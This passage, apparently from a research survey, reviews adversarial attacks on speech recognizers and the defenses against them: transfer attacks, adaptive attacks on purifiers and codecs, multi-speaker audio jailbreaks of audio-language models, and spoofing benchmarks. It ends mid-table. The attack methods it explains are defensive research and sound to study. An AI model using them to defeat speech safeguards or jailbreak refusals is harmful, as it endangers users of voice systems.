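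| AudioPure | 27.67 | 26.71 | 33.49 | 43.73 | 20.24 | 5.96 | 69.92 |
| PVP Vote | 5.75 | 64.27 | 74.18 | 79.82 | 54.29 | 75.24 | 75.31 |

The feature attack follows the same pattern as in English, but some of the other figures look wrong. With AudioPure, the error rate was 27.67% on clean speech and 5.96% under the muting attack, which would mean the attack made the speech much easier to recognize. The results for the low-pass filter and WaveGuard have the same problem to a lesser degree.

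The VMI-FGSM column is even stranger, because for seven of the eight defenses the Mandarin figure equals, to two decimal places, the English figure multiplied by 1.0319. Separate measurements in two languages shouldn't differ by a constant factor, so a copying or processing error seems likely. The English results for the feature attack don't depend on these figures, but the Mandarin table adds little independent support until someone checks it.

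### A new attack that barely worked

A new attack is not necessarily effective. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on live speech, where the attacker has to add noise before hearing the words it will cover. A language model predicts the next words from the transcript so far, and a second network uses the prediction to shape the noise.

At its most effective setting, the attack raised the word error rate (WER) of the Wav2Vec 2.0 recognizer from about 2% to 35.6%. The same noise raised HuBERT's WER to as much as 19%. Whisper-small, which had no defense and a WER of 4% on clean audio, changed by no more than about 1.5 percentage points.

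Xie and colleagues think Whisper's design protects it, partly because Whisper can use surrounding words to make up for damaged audio. A defended Whisper tested only against this attack would look very robust, but that robustness would not come from the defense.

### When the attacker copies the defense

The feature attack succeeded by using perturbations outside the usual set. Nafez and colleagues studied a more conventional kind of new attack, in which the attacker adds ordinary faint noise but computes it on a model the defender didn't use in training.

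An attacker without access to a private, fine-tuned recognizer will most likely compute attacks on the public model it was fine-tuned from. The first component of the defense, called TransferBreaker, therefore trains the private recognizer on those attacks.

The mathematics shows both why this helps and what it misses. For small changes, an attack on the public model moves the audio a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $u_b$ to which that model is most sensitive. If $L_t$ is the private model's loss, standard adversarial training roughly minimizes

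$$L_t + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L_t \rVert_q$$

and training on the public model's attacks roughly minimizes

$$L_t + \varepsilon\,\langle \nabla_x L_t,\; u_b \rangle$$

The first formula penalizes steepness in every direction, and its $q$ depends on which size limit the attacker faces. The second penalizes only the slope along $u_b$, which is much easier for the model to learn. Suppose the loss is flat along $u_b$ but rises by 5 per unit of change in some other direction. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the first penalty is then $5\varepsilon$ and the second is zero, so training on the public model's attacks would not fix that weakness.

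A defense-aware attacker can look for such weaknesses by fine-tuning the public model on different data with the same defense, then computing attacks on this surrogate. The table gives WER for Whisper-medium in Polish.

| Training | No attack | Attacks from the public model | Attacks from a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | – |
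| Public-model attacks only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% |
| Public-model attacks plus standard adversarial training | 13.1% | 30.2% | 46.8% |
| Full TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% |

A recognizer trained only on the public model's attacks had half the error of standard adversarial training against those attacks, and it was also more accurate on clean speech. But its error was 35.2 percentage points higher against attacks from the defended surrogate.

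The second component of TransferBreaker addresses this weakness by generating training attacks from a mixture of the public model's gradient and the gradient of the private model as it trains. The search starts with the public model's gradient and gradually gives more weight to the private model's until the two count equally. This favors changes that fool both models, which are the most likely to transfer from a surrogate.

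The third component works on the features inside the recognizer. It adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the private model's features for attacked speech, $h_t(x+\delta)$, and the public model's features for the clean version, $h_b(x)$:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of features. The public model serves as a fixed reference during training. Without one, the private model could satisfy the penalty by giving all speech the same features, which would make it useless. In nine combinations of language and recognizer, adding this penalty lowered WER under attacks generated with the public model by 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points.

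The full method protects slightly less against the expected attacker but more against the defense-aware one. In Polish, the word error rate rose by 1.8 percentage points under attacks from the public model and fell by 13.5 under attacks from the surrogate. Across six combinations of language and recognizer, the full method lowered the error rate by 11 to 18 percentage points under surrogate attacks and raised it by about two points or less under attacks from the public model.

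A recognizer that still gets 44% of words wrong can't reliably carry out spoken commands, even if it does better than the alternatives. Nafez and colleagues also already knew about the surrogate attack when they designed the full method, and they built its second component to counter it. The improvement therefore shows that a defender can repair a weakness after finding it, but not how TransferBreaker would do against something like the feature attack, which would test a different part of the argument.

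Adversarial training also looks weaker against familiar noise in these results than in the English table. The standard version removed 55% of the error from transferred attacks in Polish, while cross-entropy training removed 93% of the error from PGD in English. The languages, models and attack settings all differ, so neither figure reliably predicts how well another recognizer would do.

### Spoken requests that an assistant should refuse

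Some newer voice assistants pass audio to a language model that answers it directly. Attackers can try to jailbreak these models, which means getting them to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, for instance by spreading a request across a conversation between several speakers. The correct output for such a request is a refusal, so a defense that restores the refusal is a complete defense.

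Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, could largely tell harmful requests from harmless ones using activity in the middle layers of six audio-language models, even when a jailbreak succeeded and the models answered the harmful requests. Their defense adds a small network that estimates the risk at those layers. If the estimate is high, additional weights in later layers push the model toward refusing.

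The defense was trained on three collections of audio jailbreaks. The training was then repeated with one collection left out, and the defense was tested on that collection. The table shows the percentage of responses that a separate safety model classified as unsafe.

| Test | No defense | Collection included in training | Collection withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 tests | 17.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
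| Voxtral Small on AJailBench | 18.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% |
| Voxtral Small on JALMBench | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.2% |
| Voxtral Small on SACRED-Bench | 26.4% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

On average, the defense kept most of its benefit against the withheld collections, a much better result than adversarial training achieved against the feature attack. But on two of its three tests, Voxtral Small, the largest of the six models, lost more than half of the protection that the defense had provided with full training.

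The test is also milder than it may sound, because the collections that remained in training may have contained jailbreaks similar to the withheld ones, and Liao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the risk estimate. With a collection withheld, the defense also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by an average of 6.9 percentage points. For Gemma 4 E4B, the rate roughly doubled from 10.8%.

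Results for *SARSteer* (2025), an earlier defense, varied with the test. In its developers' experiments, it reduced the success rate of PGD attacks on one model from 24.4% to 6.0%. Against an attack that repeatedly rewords the request, it reduced the success rate on another model from 58.0% to 10.0%, although that test had only 50 samples. When Liao and colleagues tested SARSteer on conversations with several speakers, 26.9% of responses were still unsafe, compared with 42.5% without a defense, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 41.6 percentage points. Liao and colleagues were comparing it with their own method, so SARSteer might do better in a neutral test.

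## Cleaning the audio before recognition

If a defense removed everything an attacker had added to a recording, the defender wouldn't need to know which attack was used. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue for cleaning audio with a generative model for this reason. They expect such a model to work against diverse attacks because it doesn't need training on particular ones.

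No cleaner can undo every possible change. If an attacker replaces the owner's command with a perfect recording of the owner giving a different one, the cleaner can't distinguish it from live speech. Input cleaning therefore relies on an assumption about what attacks have in common instead of a list of known attacks.

### Discarding what speech doesn't need

The simplest cleaners discard parts of the signal that a recognizer can do without. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, studied five of them:

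- Quantization rounds every sample to one of 64 levels.
- Downsampling cuts the recording from 16,000 samples per second to 6,000, then estimates the missing ones.
- Filtering weakens very low and very high frequencies.
- Mel inversion measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over time, throws the waveform away, and estimates a new one from the energies.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond window by a filter that imitates the speaker's vocal tract, then passes random noise through the filter to make new audio.

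Quantization relies on the attacker's changes being small, and filtering relies on them being at frequencies where speech has little energy. Mel inversion and LPC rely on the changes being lost when a program rebuilds the sound from a summary of what people hear.

WaveGuard is a detector that transcribes a recording before and after one of these transformations and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ by too many characters. This works when a disturbance too small to affect the transcript of ordinary speech changes the transcript of attacked speech. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector classified at least 98.5% of recordings correctly with each of the five transformations. Accuracy was lower, between 83% and 92%, against a single precomputed noise that spoils the transcript of any recording it is added to.

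The same transformations can serve as a complete defense if the system acts on the second transcript. In one example, an attack made DeepSpeech output "browse to evil dot com", and Mel inversion recovered the speaker's original sentence with one letter missing. Attacks designed to survive playback in a room were harder to remove. After quantization, one was still transcribed as "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment", which is close to what the attacker wanted.

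### An attacker who knows the cleaner

In these tests the attacker computed the changes on the bare recognizer and didn't know that a cleaner would process them. An adaptive attacker knows how the cleaner works, including its settings, and attacks the cleaner and the recognizer as one system. If $g$ is the cleaner, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{r} \big[ L(\theta, g_r(x + \delta), y) \big]$$

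Here $r$ stands for any random choices the cleaner makes, such as the noise it adds. The attacker can't predict $r$, so the attack averages the loss over many samples of it, a technique called expectation over transformation.

An attacker who knows the cleaning method may also change goals. To get past WaveGuard, an attacker needs the target phrase to appear in the transcripts of both the original and the cleaned recording, so Hussain and colleagues' adaptive attack has a loss term for each.

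A defense can pass an adaptive test because the attack used was weak. Yang and colleagues' half-recording check seemed to withstand an informed attacker when the check split the recording at a random point. Hussain and colleagues report that other researchers later optimized an attack for several split points at once and fooled the check every time, with little added noise.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

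Cleaning the audio can stop an attacker's search without making the recognizer any safer. Quantization, for example, might round the 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit sample to 64 levels, with 1,024 values on each. A tiny change to a sample almost never moves it to a different level, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. The recognizer is still vulnerable, because a change that moves enough samples to different levels will reach it, and an attacker may find such a change by other means.

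Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called such gradients "obfuscated" and warned that they give a false sense of security. To get around this, they ran the real cleaner to compute the system's output but replaced it with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The crudest approximation assumes the cleaner returns its input unchanged. Testers use it because they cannot learn from a zero gradient whether a defense works, and even a rough direction may lead to a successful attack.

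That crude version, which assumes that the defense leaves its input unchanged, defeated all seven image defenses of this kind that two earlier studies tried it on, according to Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. It was less reliable on audio. Chen and colleagues tested 22 transformations on systems that identify who is speaking. The crude approximation defeated MP3 and AAC compression when the bit rate varied with the sound, but not when the bit rate was constant. Their measurements showed that constant-rate compression changed the audio much more, which makes it a poor approximation to assume no change. Chen and colleagues concluded that the attack needed a better approximation, so its failure is weak evidence that constant-rate compression is an effective defense.

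### How loud must the attack become?

Hussain and colleagues had the same problem with Mel inversion and LPC. The crude approximation didn't work, so they wrote differentiable versions of both and attacked again. The table gives the average peak change to the audio, on the 16-bit scale, at which the detector did no better than guessing. Fooling the recognizer alone took a peak change of 81.

| Transformation | Peak change | Loudness relative to the speech |
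|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB |
| Quantization | 215 | −36.7 dB |
| Downsampling | 342 | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB |

Filtering caught 99.5% of the attacks by someone unaware of it, but added almost no protection against an attacker who knew about it. Mel inversion and LPC forced that attacker to make a change more than 25 times as large as the undefended recognizer required. The change had about a sixth or a seventh of the amplitude of the speech, so anyone in the room would hear it.

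The attacker in this test wanted an exact phrase, which is a demanding goal. When Żelasko and colleagues attacked through their vocoder, which also rebuilds the audio, they never got the chosen phrase but still ruined the transcript. Rebuilding the audio seems to make it hard to force particular words into the transcript, but it may do much less against an attacker who only wants to ruin it.

*Dompteur* (2021) removes inaudible sound from the recognizer's training audio as well as from its input. A band-pass filter keeps frequencies between 200 and 7,000 Hz, and a psychoacoustic filter removes sounds that louder ones mask. The recognizer, built with the Kaldi toolkit, is trained on the filtered audio, so it shouldn't depend on the sounds the filters remove. The researchers attacked it using gradients computed through both filters, at seven strengths of psychoacoustic filtering, and could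 still produce working adversarial examples.

The recognizer therefore still has weak points, but an attacker has to exploit them through the part of the sound that people can hear. This helps if someone is there to notice, but it offers little protection when nobody is around.

### Drowning the attack in noise

AudioPure, the method of Wu and colleagues, relies on a diffusion model. Such a model learns to turn noise into realistic audio by removing a little of the noise at a time. AudioPure uses only the end of that process. It first mixes the incoming recording $x$ with random noise $z$:

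$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_n}\, z$$

The number of steps $n$ determines how much noise is added. With the public model that AudioPure uses, one step adds noise with a typical size of about 0.01 per sample, on a scale from −1 to 1, and three steps add about 0.024. Both are much larger than an attack limited to 0.002 per sample. The diffusion model then removes the noise in the same number of steps, and the output should sound like the original speech. The method depends on the noise masking the attack but not the words.

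Wu and colleagues tested it on recordings of single spoken digits. The attacker ran 100 steps of PGD, computing gradients through the entire cleaning process. The figures are percentages of digits recognized correctly.

| Defense | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.002 | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.253 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Low-pass filter | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Adversarial training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 100 | 71 | 65 |
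| AudioPure | 97 | 84 | 84 |

For one second of audio, an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.253 allows every change that the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, and many others. Adversarial training lost six points when the attacker used the $\ell_2$ limit instead, and AudioPure lost none. This supports the claim that how well cleaning works depends less on the kind of attack, although a six-point difference is small. Against an attack that only queries the system, adversarial training scored 92% and AudioPure scored 86%.

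Transcribing a sentence is much harder than choosing among ten digits. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) put the same kind of cleaner in front of DeepSpeech and attacked 900 sentences. These are their results for the longest sentences. Character accuracy is 100% minus the share of characters the recognizer got wrong.

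| Noise steps | Attacks that produced the target phrase | Character accuracy, clean | Character accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.33% | 86.07% | 24.67% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 73.99% | 35.58% |
| 2 | 0% | 64.84% | 40.05% |
| 4 | 0% | 52.16% | 44.90% |

Two cleaning steps stopped every attack from producing its target phrase, but the system recovered only 40% of the characters in the speaker's words. Das and colleagues' compression experiment had the same outcome. The cleaning is therefore not a complete defense for the speaker, although Kühne and colleagues describe it as one. They also didn't test an attacker who knew about the cleaner.

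How much a cleaner harms the transcription of clean speech depends partly on the recognizer. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 clean audiobook recordings through one step of AudioPure. A large version of Whisper transcribed them with a word error rate (WER) of 3.20%, compared with 3.88% without AudioPure. Whisper copes with noise far better than DeepSpeech, so a cleaner that ruins one recognizer's transcripts may be harmless to another.

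### Is it the noise or the denoising?

Bai and colleagues mainly studied speaker verification, where a system decides whether a speaker is who they claim to be. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects real users at the same rate as it wrongly accepts impostors. An attack raised it from 1.25% to 69.35%. One step of AudioPure brought it down to 3.85%, and adding the noise without the denoising brought it down to 4.05%.

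The diffusion model seems almost useless by that measure, but these attacks ignored the cleaner. The results changed when the attacker took it into account.

| Defense | Equal error rate, unaware attacker | Equal error rate, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| AudioPure | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Plain noise of about the same size | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| Learned noise | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Learned noise, then a matching denoiser | 5.45% | 20.60% |

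Plain noise and AudioPure worked equally well against the unaware attacker, but then one failed four times as often as the other. In Bai and colleagues' own method, learned noise, a network shapes part of the noise to suit each recording.

Adding a denoiser to the learned noise nearly doubled the error (bottom row), which makes it doubtful that denoising protects the system. AudioPure's denoiser might remove more of an adaptive attack, or it might just make the attacker's gradients less useful. Bai and colleagues don't mention averaging over the random noise in their adaptive attack, so a more thorough attack could well raise these figures. But Wu and colleagues did average over the noise in one of their tests on digits, and it made hardly any difference.

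### Neural codecs

A neural audio codec uses one network to compress sound into a short list of codes and another to turn the codes back into sound. This makes it well suited to cleaning audio, because a small change to the audio may not change the codes. Prescott and colleagues used three codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, to show how a test of this cleaning can go wrong.

The codecs work in stages, each with a codebook, which is a fixed list of values. Each stage picks the entry closest to what the earlier stages left over. Real entries are lists of numbers, but a simplified example can use single numbers. Suppose the network represents a moment of sound as 3.37, the first codebook holds whole numbers, and the second holds tenths. The codec stores 3, leaving 0.37, which it stores as 0.4. If an attacker shifts the sound's representation to 3.41, the codec still stores 3 and 0.4, which removes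 the attack. A third codebook of hundredths would store different values for 3.37 and 3.41 and so preserve the attack.

Near a boundary, the codec can enlarge a small change. A shift from 3.44 to 3.46 changes the second code from 0.4 to 0.5, so a change of 0.02 becomes one of 0.1. An attacker who can find such boundaries could use the codec to make an attack larger.

Prescott and colleagues began with an attacker who didn't know about the codec. With changes of at most 0.001, this attacker raised the WER of Whisper-base from 5.25% to 38.46%. Random noise of the same size had no effect, so the damage came from the attack's structure, not its loudness. Running the audio through the codec, Mimi, brought the WER down to 8.94%, removing 89% of the error the attack had added.

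A middling number of codebooks generally gave the lowest error, because the codec garbled the speech with very few and kept the attack with many. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper less. They made another recognizer, wav2vec 2.0, less accurate, because compression at such low bit rates did more harm than the attack. With MP3, its WER under attack rose from 10.06% to 17.51%.

The next attack was a standard adaptive one, which averages over slightly varied inputs and treats the codec as if it returned its input unchanged. The table shows Whisper's WER. All formats are at about 4.5 kilobits per second except MP3, whose minimum is 8.

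| Format | Unaware attack, 0.001 | Adaptive, 0.005 | Adaptive, 0.01 | Adaptive, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 19.59% | 59.15% | 104.69% | 107.46% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 21.87% | 32.57% | 55.08% |
| EnCodec | 10.53% | 7.10% | 11.15% | 24.66% |
| DAC | 11.07% | 7.03% | 8.70% | 16.09% |
| Mimi | 8.94% | 7.04% | 10.77% | 23.15% |

The neural codecs look excellent here, and DAC is now ahead of Mimi at the larger sizes. But the 0.005 column is suspicious. For all three neural codecs, an attacker who knew about the codec and could make changes five times as large did less damage than one who knew nothing about it. The first attacker could have reused the smaller attack, which is well within the limit, so the adaptive attack failed to find more damaging changes that were available.

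Prescott and colleagues confirmed this by watching the attack's progress. The loss it was trying to raise had barely moved. They then built an attack that models how the codec chooses codes. When computing gradients, it replaces the single closest entry with a weighted average of all the entries $e_j$ in a codebook, where the weight on each depends on its distance from the value $r$ that the stage has to encode:

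$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\lVert r - e_j \rVert^2 / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(-\lVert r - e_k \rVert^2 / \tau)}$$

The number $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the nearest codebook entry. For example, suppose the value is 0.44 and the codebook contains only 0.4 and 0.5. With $\tau$ at 0.01, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and the average is 0.445. With $\tau$ at 0.001, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the average is 0.412, close to the 0.4 that the real codec would pick. In both cases, moving the value toward 0.5 also raises the average, so the gradient now points toward the boundary. The attack lowers $\tau$ as it runs, and the researchers always measured the result on the real codec.

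This attack was much more effective. At size 0.005 it generally produced the highest error of the three, and the increase was largest for codecs with few or a moderate number of codebooks. The middle settings mostly lost their advantage, and error tended to fall or level off as the number of codebooks grew, with exceptions such as DAC in front of Whisper. An engineer who chose a middle setting because it did best against the unaware attacker could lose that advantage against an informed one.

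Even these results aren't a worst case, because Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for $\tau$ instead of tuning it for each codec. They also tested only attacks that spoil the transcript under an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

### Cleaning combined with adversarial training

A builder could also train the recognizer on attacks that pass through the cleaner. Chen and colleagues tried this with a network that identifies 251 speakers. Most of the cleaners in their study had done badly against adaptive attackers when used alone, and several made adversarial training worse. Their own method, feature compression, was the exception. It groups similar moments of a recording, starting from a random choice of groups, and passes the average of each group to the network.

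The table gives the percentage of recordings identified correctly. The PGD attacker knew about the cleaner. Kenansville, an attack based on signal processing, was not used in the training.

| Defense | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Adversarial training | 95.67 | 53.83 | 0.03 |
| With downsampling | 95.32 | 44.06 | 0.69 |
| With added noise | 95.57 | 59.22 | 39.80 |
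| With feature compression | 97.81 | 85.50 | 39.94 |

Adversarial training alone gave no protection against Kenansville, a clear example in speaker recognition of what the 2023 survey warned about. The two randomized cleaners did much better, but Chen and colleagues think the randomness disrupts Kenansville's search, and an attack that accounted for this might succeed more often.

They then strengthened the PGD attack on 1,000 of the recordings, averaging over more random draws and taking smaller steps until the results stopped changing. Accuracy fell to 60.62% with feature compression and to 47.0% with adversarial training alone, so the true benefit of feature compression was closer to 14 points than to the 32 in the table. The stronger attack took 27,500 passes through the model for each recording, compared with 100 before, which would slow down someone attacking thousands of recordings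 but would hardly hinder someone who needs only one.

### What cleaning still assumes

Input cleaning lets a defender stop assuming that future attacks will resemble examples collected in advance. AudioPure's equal scores under two kinds of limit are the best evidence for this. Some cleaners still depend on that assumption because their builders train them on attacks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *MAPE*, a study of image classifiers, that such cleaners lose much of their effect when the attacker uses a different surrogate model. The loss isn't inevitable, though. Bai and colleagues trained their noise on attacks against one speaker-verification network, and it kept the equal error rate below 3% on three others, at least when the attacker didn't know about the noise.

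All of these methods still rely on the attack being fine detail added to the speech. AudioPure protected Whisper well against PGD, but hardly at all against the attack that alters speech features and resynthesizes the recording. A diffusion model moves audio toward natural speech, and those recordings already sounded natural, so there was probably little for it to remove. A command sent by laser contains no such added detail.

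Cleaning also depends on how large the attack is. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that diffusion cleaners typically add the same amount of noise to every recording. Bai and colleagues tried a version of AudioPure that sets the amount for each recording, and it did slightly worse than the version with a fixed amount. Wu and colleagues measured how the choice of amount affects accuracy, using 10 steps of PGD through the cleaner. The figures are again percentages of spoken digits recognized correctly.

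| Attack limit | 1 noise step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 76 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

A defender who tuned this cleaner against attacks of 0.002 would choose a single step, which scores 94% against them but zero against attacks eight times as large. Five steps would score 69% against the larger attacks, but ten points lower than a single step against attacks of 0.002.

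## Testing with attacks withheld from the defender

Defenders can test a cleaner like AudioPure against larger versions of a known attack, but not against an attack that doesn't exist yet. As a substitute, evaluators usually withhold an existing attack from a defense's developers and use it only in the final test.

Builders can tune a defense to an attack even when it is absent from the training data, because they may use results under that attack to decide when to stop training, how much noise to add and which version to release. Suppose a builder trains ten versions of a recognizer, and their accuracy under the withheld attack differs only by luck, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten will typically beat the average by about 4.6 points, and none of that gain will carry over to other attacks.

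The attacks also need to be comparable in strength. Testing a range of attack sizes shows where a defense starts to fail, but comparing different kinds of attack requires a common measure of strength.

### Scores relative to a specialist

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used the best accuracy that a network can reach by training on the attack itself. Their benchmark for image classifiers, ImageNet-UA, originally scored a model $M$ under an attack $A$ as

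$$\text{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_k \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy against an attack of size $\varepsilon_k$, and $\text{ATA}$ is the best accuracy of a specialist, a network trained on that attack. If specialists reach 80%, 60% and 40% at three sizes and the tested model reaches 60%, 30% and 0%, the score is 100 × 90/180 = 50.

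Dividing the model's accuracy by the specialist's separates attacks that are hard for any model to resist from attacks that this model hasn't learned to resist. An accuracy of 30% is fairly good if the specialist reaches 35%, but bad if it reaches 90%.

Kaufmann and colleagues used the same measure to set the range of attack sizes. For a version of the test on CIFAR10 photographs, they started with a small change and kept doubling it until the accuracy of a network trained on the attack fell below 40%. The largest size of each attack was therefore about equally hard for the network trained on it.

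The experiment used 48 networks, trained on photographs from 100 categories with eight attacks at six sizes each. The training attacks mostly ran for 10 steps and the test attacks for 200. For networks trained only on $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ changes, the other six attacks were withheld: $\ell_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, and three that draw fog, snow or a striped noise pattern over the picture.

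Raising the $\ell_\infty$ training limit from 4 to 16 brightness levels out of 255 increased the score under $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average over the six withheld attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. A builder who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have chosen the network that was worse on average against the six withheld attacks. Both networks were still much better than an undefended network, which averaged 14.0.

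Training on $\ell_2$ attacks worked better, averaging 50.7, and helped against every withheld attack except fog. Training on $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together took twice as much computation and averaged 50.9. For each attack in the set, at least one network scored above 80, so even the best general-purpose training averaged far below the best scores on individual attacks.

Networks gained some protection without adversarial training. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image, raised one standard network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on clean images. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its average only from 13.4 to 19.0. Whisper's huge training set similarly gave it little protection against projected gradient descent.

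### A larger set of attacks

In a later revision, Kaufmann and colleagues expanded the collection to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Eight make up the main test, and builders can tune their defenses on the other eleven, so they are much less tempted to tune on the test. A study with volunteers checked that people could still recognize the altered pictures.

The revised score is the plain average accuracy over the eight attacks, with no comparison to a specialist. These are some of the results, in percent.

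| Network | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack | Average of eight | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defense | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on $\ell_\infty$ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, trained on $\ell_2$ | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge, no adversarial training | 86.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on $\ell_\infty$ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
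| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

DINOv2, a large general-purpose image model, had the highest average despite doing poorly under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. ConvNeXt-V2-huge had no resistance to that attack, yet it had a higher average than the ResNet-50 trained to resist it. The networks differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. But it shows that networks' ranking under the familiar attack can be nearly useless for predicting their ranking under new ones.

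### The worst attack out of 180

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) returned to comparing each model with a specialist. It tested 16 defended CIFAR10 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Some of the classifiers had trained on a few of these 180 attacks, but none on more than a small fraction.

A network trained on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks had the best average score, 67.76, where 100 would match the specialists. A network trained only on $\ell_2$ attacks, with a million extra synthetic images, scored 65.44.

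When each model was judged by its worst attack, the best score was 3.30, which means that if a specialist got 60% of images right, the model got about 2%. Guessing among ten categories would get 10% right under any attack, so every defense did worse than guessing on at least one attack. The best score came from perceptual adversarial training with the variation penalty described earlier, a method that wasn't among the top three on average.

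Attacks that move pixels around were generally the hardest to defend against. The best defense scored an average of 38.48 against elastic warping over the 20 attack strengths. In a separate experiment, longer training raised a network's average score but lowered its worst-case score, and elastic warping caused the drop.

Dai and colleagues admitted only classifiers that always give the same output for the same input and have usable gradients, because their attacks might not measure the robustness of other models accurately. A similar test for speech would have to handle randomized cleaners like AudioPure, which this rule would exclude.

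### Fake voices and the ASVspoof challenges

Speech researchers have tested detectors against withheld attacks since 2015 in ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in telling real voices from synthetic, converted or replayed ones. The entries are detection-only defenses because they flag fake voices without repairing the audio.

The challenges commonly report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a system rejects the same share of real voices as it accepts of fake ones. The table shows the winning systems' results for synthetic and converted voices.

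| Edition | Attacks given to builders | Attacks in the final test | EER, known attacks | EER, unknown attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5 | Those 5 and 5 new ones | 0.408% | 2.013% |
| 2019 | 6 | 2 of those and 11 new ones | 0.22% overall | 0.22% overall |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | 16 | 16 different ones | None tested | 8.61%, or 2.59% with outside data |

*ASVspoof 2015* (Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2015) presented the first ASVspoof challenge as a remedy for the lack of common standards, which made results hard to compare. According to *Anti-spoofing Methods for Automatic Speaker Verification System* (2017), the winner made about five times as many errors on unknown attacks as on known ones, and the entry that did best on known attacks came fourth on unknown ones.

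The new attacks seem to have caused the extra errors. In *Using Deep Learning for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on Speech Signals* (2015), which describes another entry, error on known attacks was about the same in the final test as in development, and it rose clearly only for unknown attacks. One method had an EER near 1% on three of the five unknown attacks, so most of its errors on unknown attacks came from the other two.

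### When a variation is harder than a new attack

*ASVspoof 2019* (Todisco, Wang and colleagues, 2019) pooled known and new attacks in the error rates published for the 2019 edition. *ASVspoof 2019* (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021) later compared results on the two groups for the five best entries. It also divided the new attacks into "varied" attacks, which shared one of two major components with an attack used in training, and "unknown" attacks, which shared neither.

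The detectors did about as well on the unknown attacks as on the known ones, and sometimes better. They did worse on the varied attacks, mostly because of A17, which converts one person's voice into another's. Nautsch and colleagues concluded that knowing part of an attack may be of little use and that detectors were overfitting. One difficult attack is weak evidence for that, but it does show that an attack's resemblance to the training data doesn't reliably predict how hard it will be to detect.

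A17 also shows why strength must be judged carefully. Nautsch and colleagues used a cost that combines the detector's mistakes with those of the speaker-verification system it protects. Although the winner's cost was 0.069 overall and 0.442 for A17 alone, it was nearly perfect on A17, where a perfect detector would have had a cost of 0.422. The runner-up did much worse on A17, with a cost of 0.778.

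A17 barely fooled the verification system, raising its equal error rate only from 2.48% to 3.92%. The attack would matter more for a smart speaker that accepts commands from any voice and relies on the detector alone.

### Simulated rooms and real ones

The 2019 challenge also covered replayed recordings. To control the conditions, the organizers simulated rooms and loudspeakers, and used different settings for the final test. They also ran the entries on a hidden set of real replays, which didn't count toward the ranking.

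| Detector | EER, simulated replays | EER, real replays |
|---|---|---|
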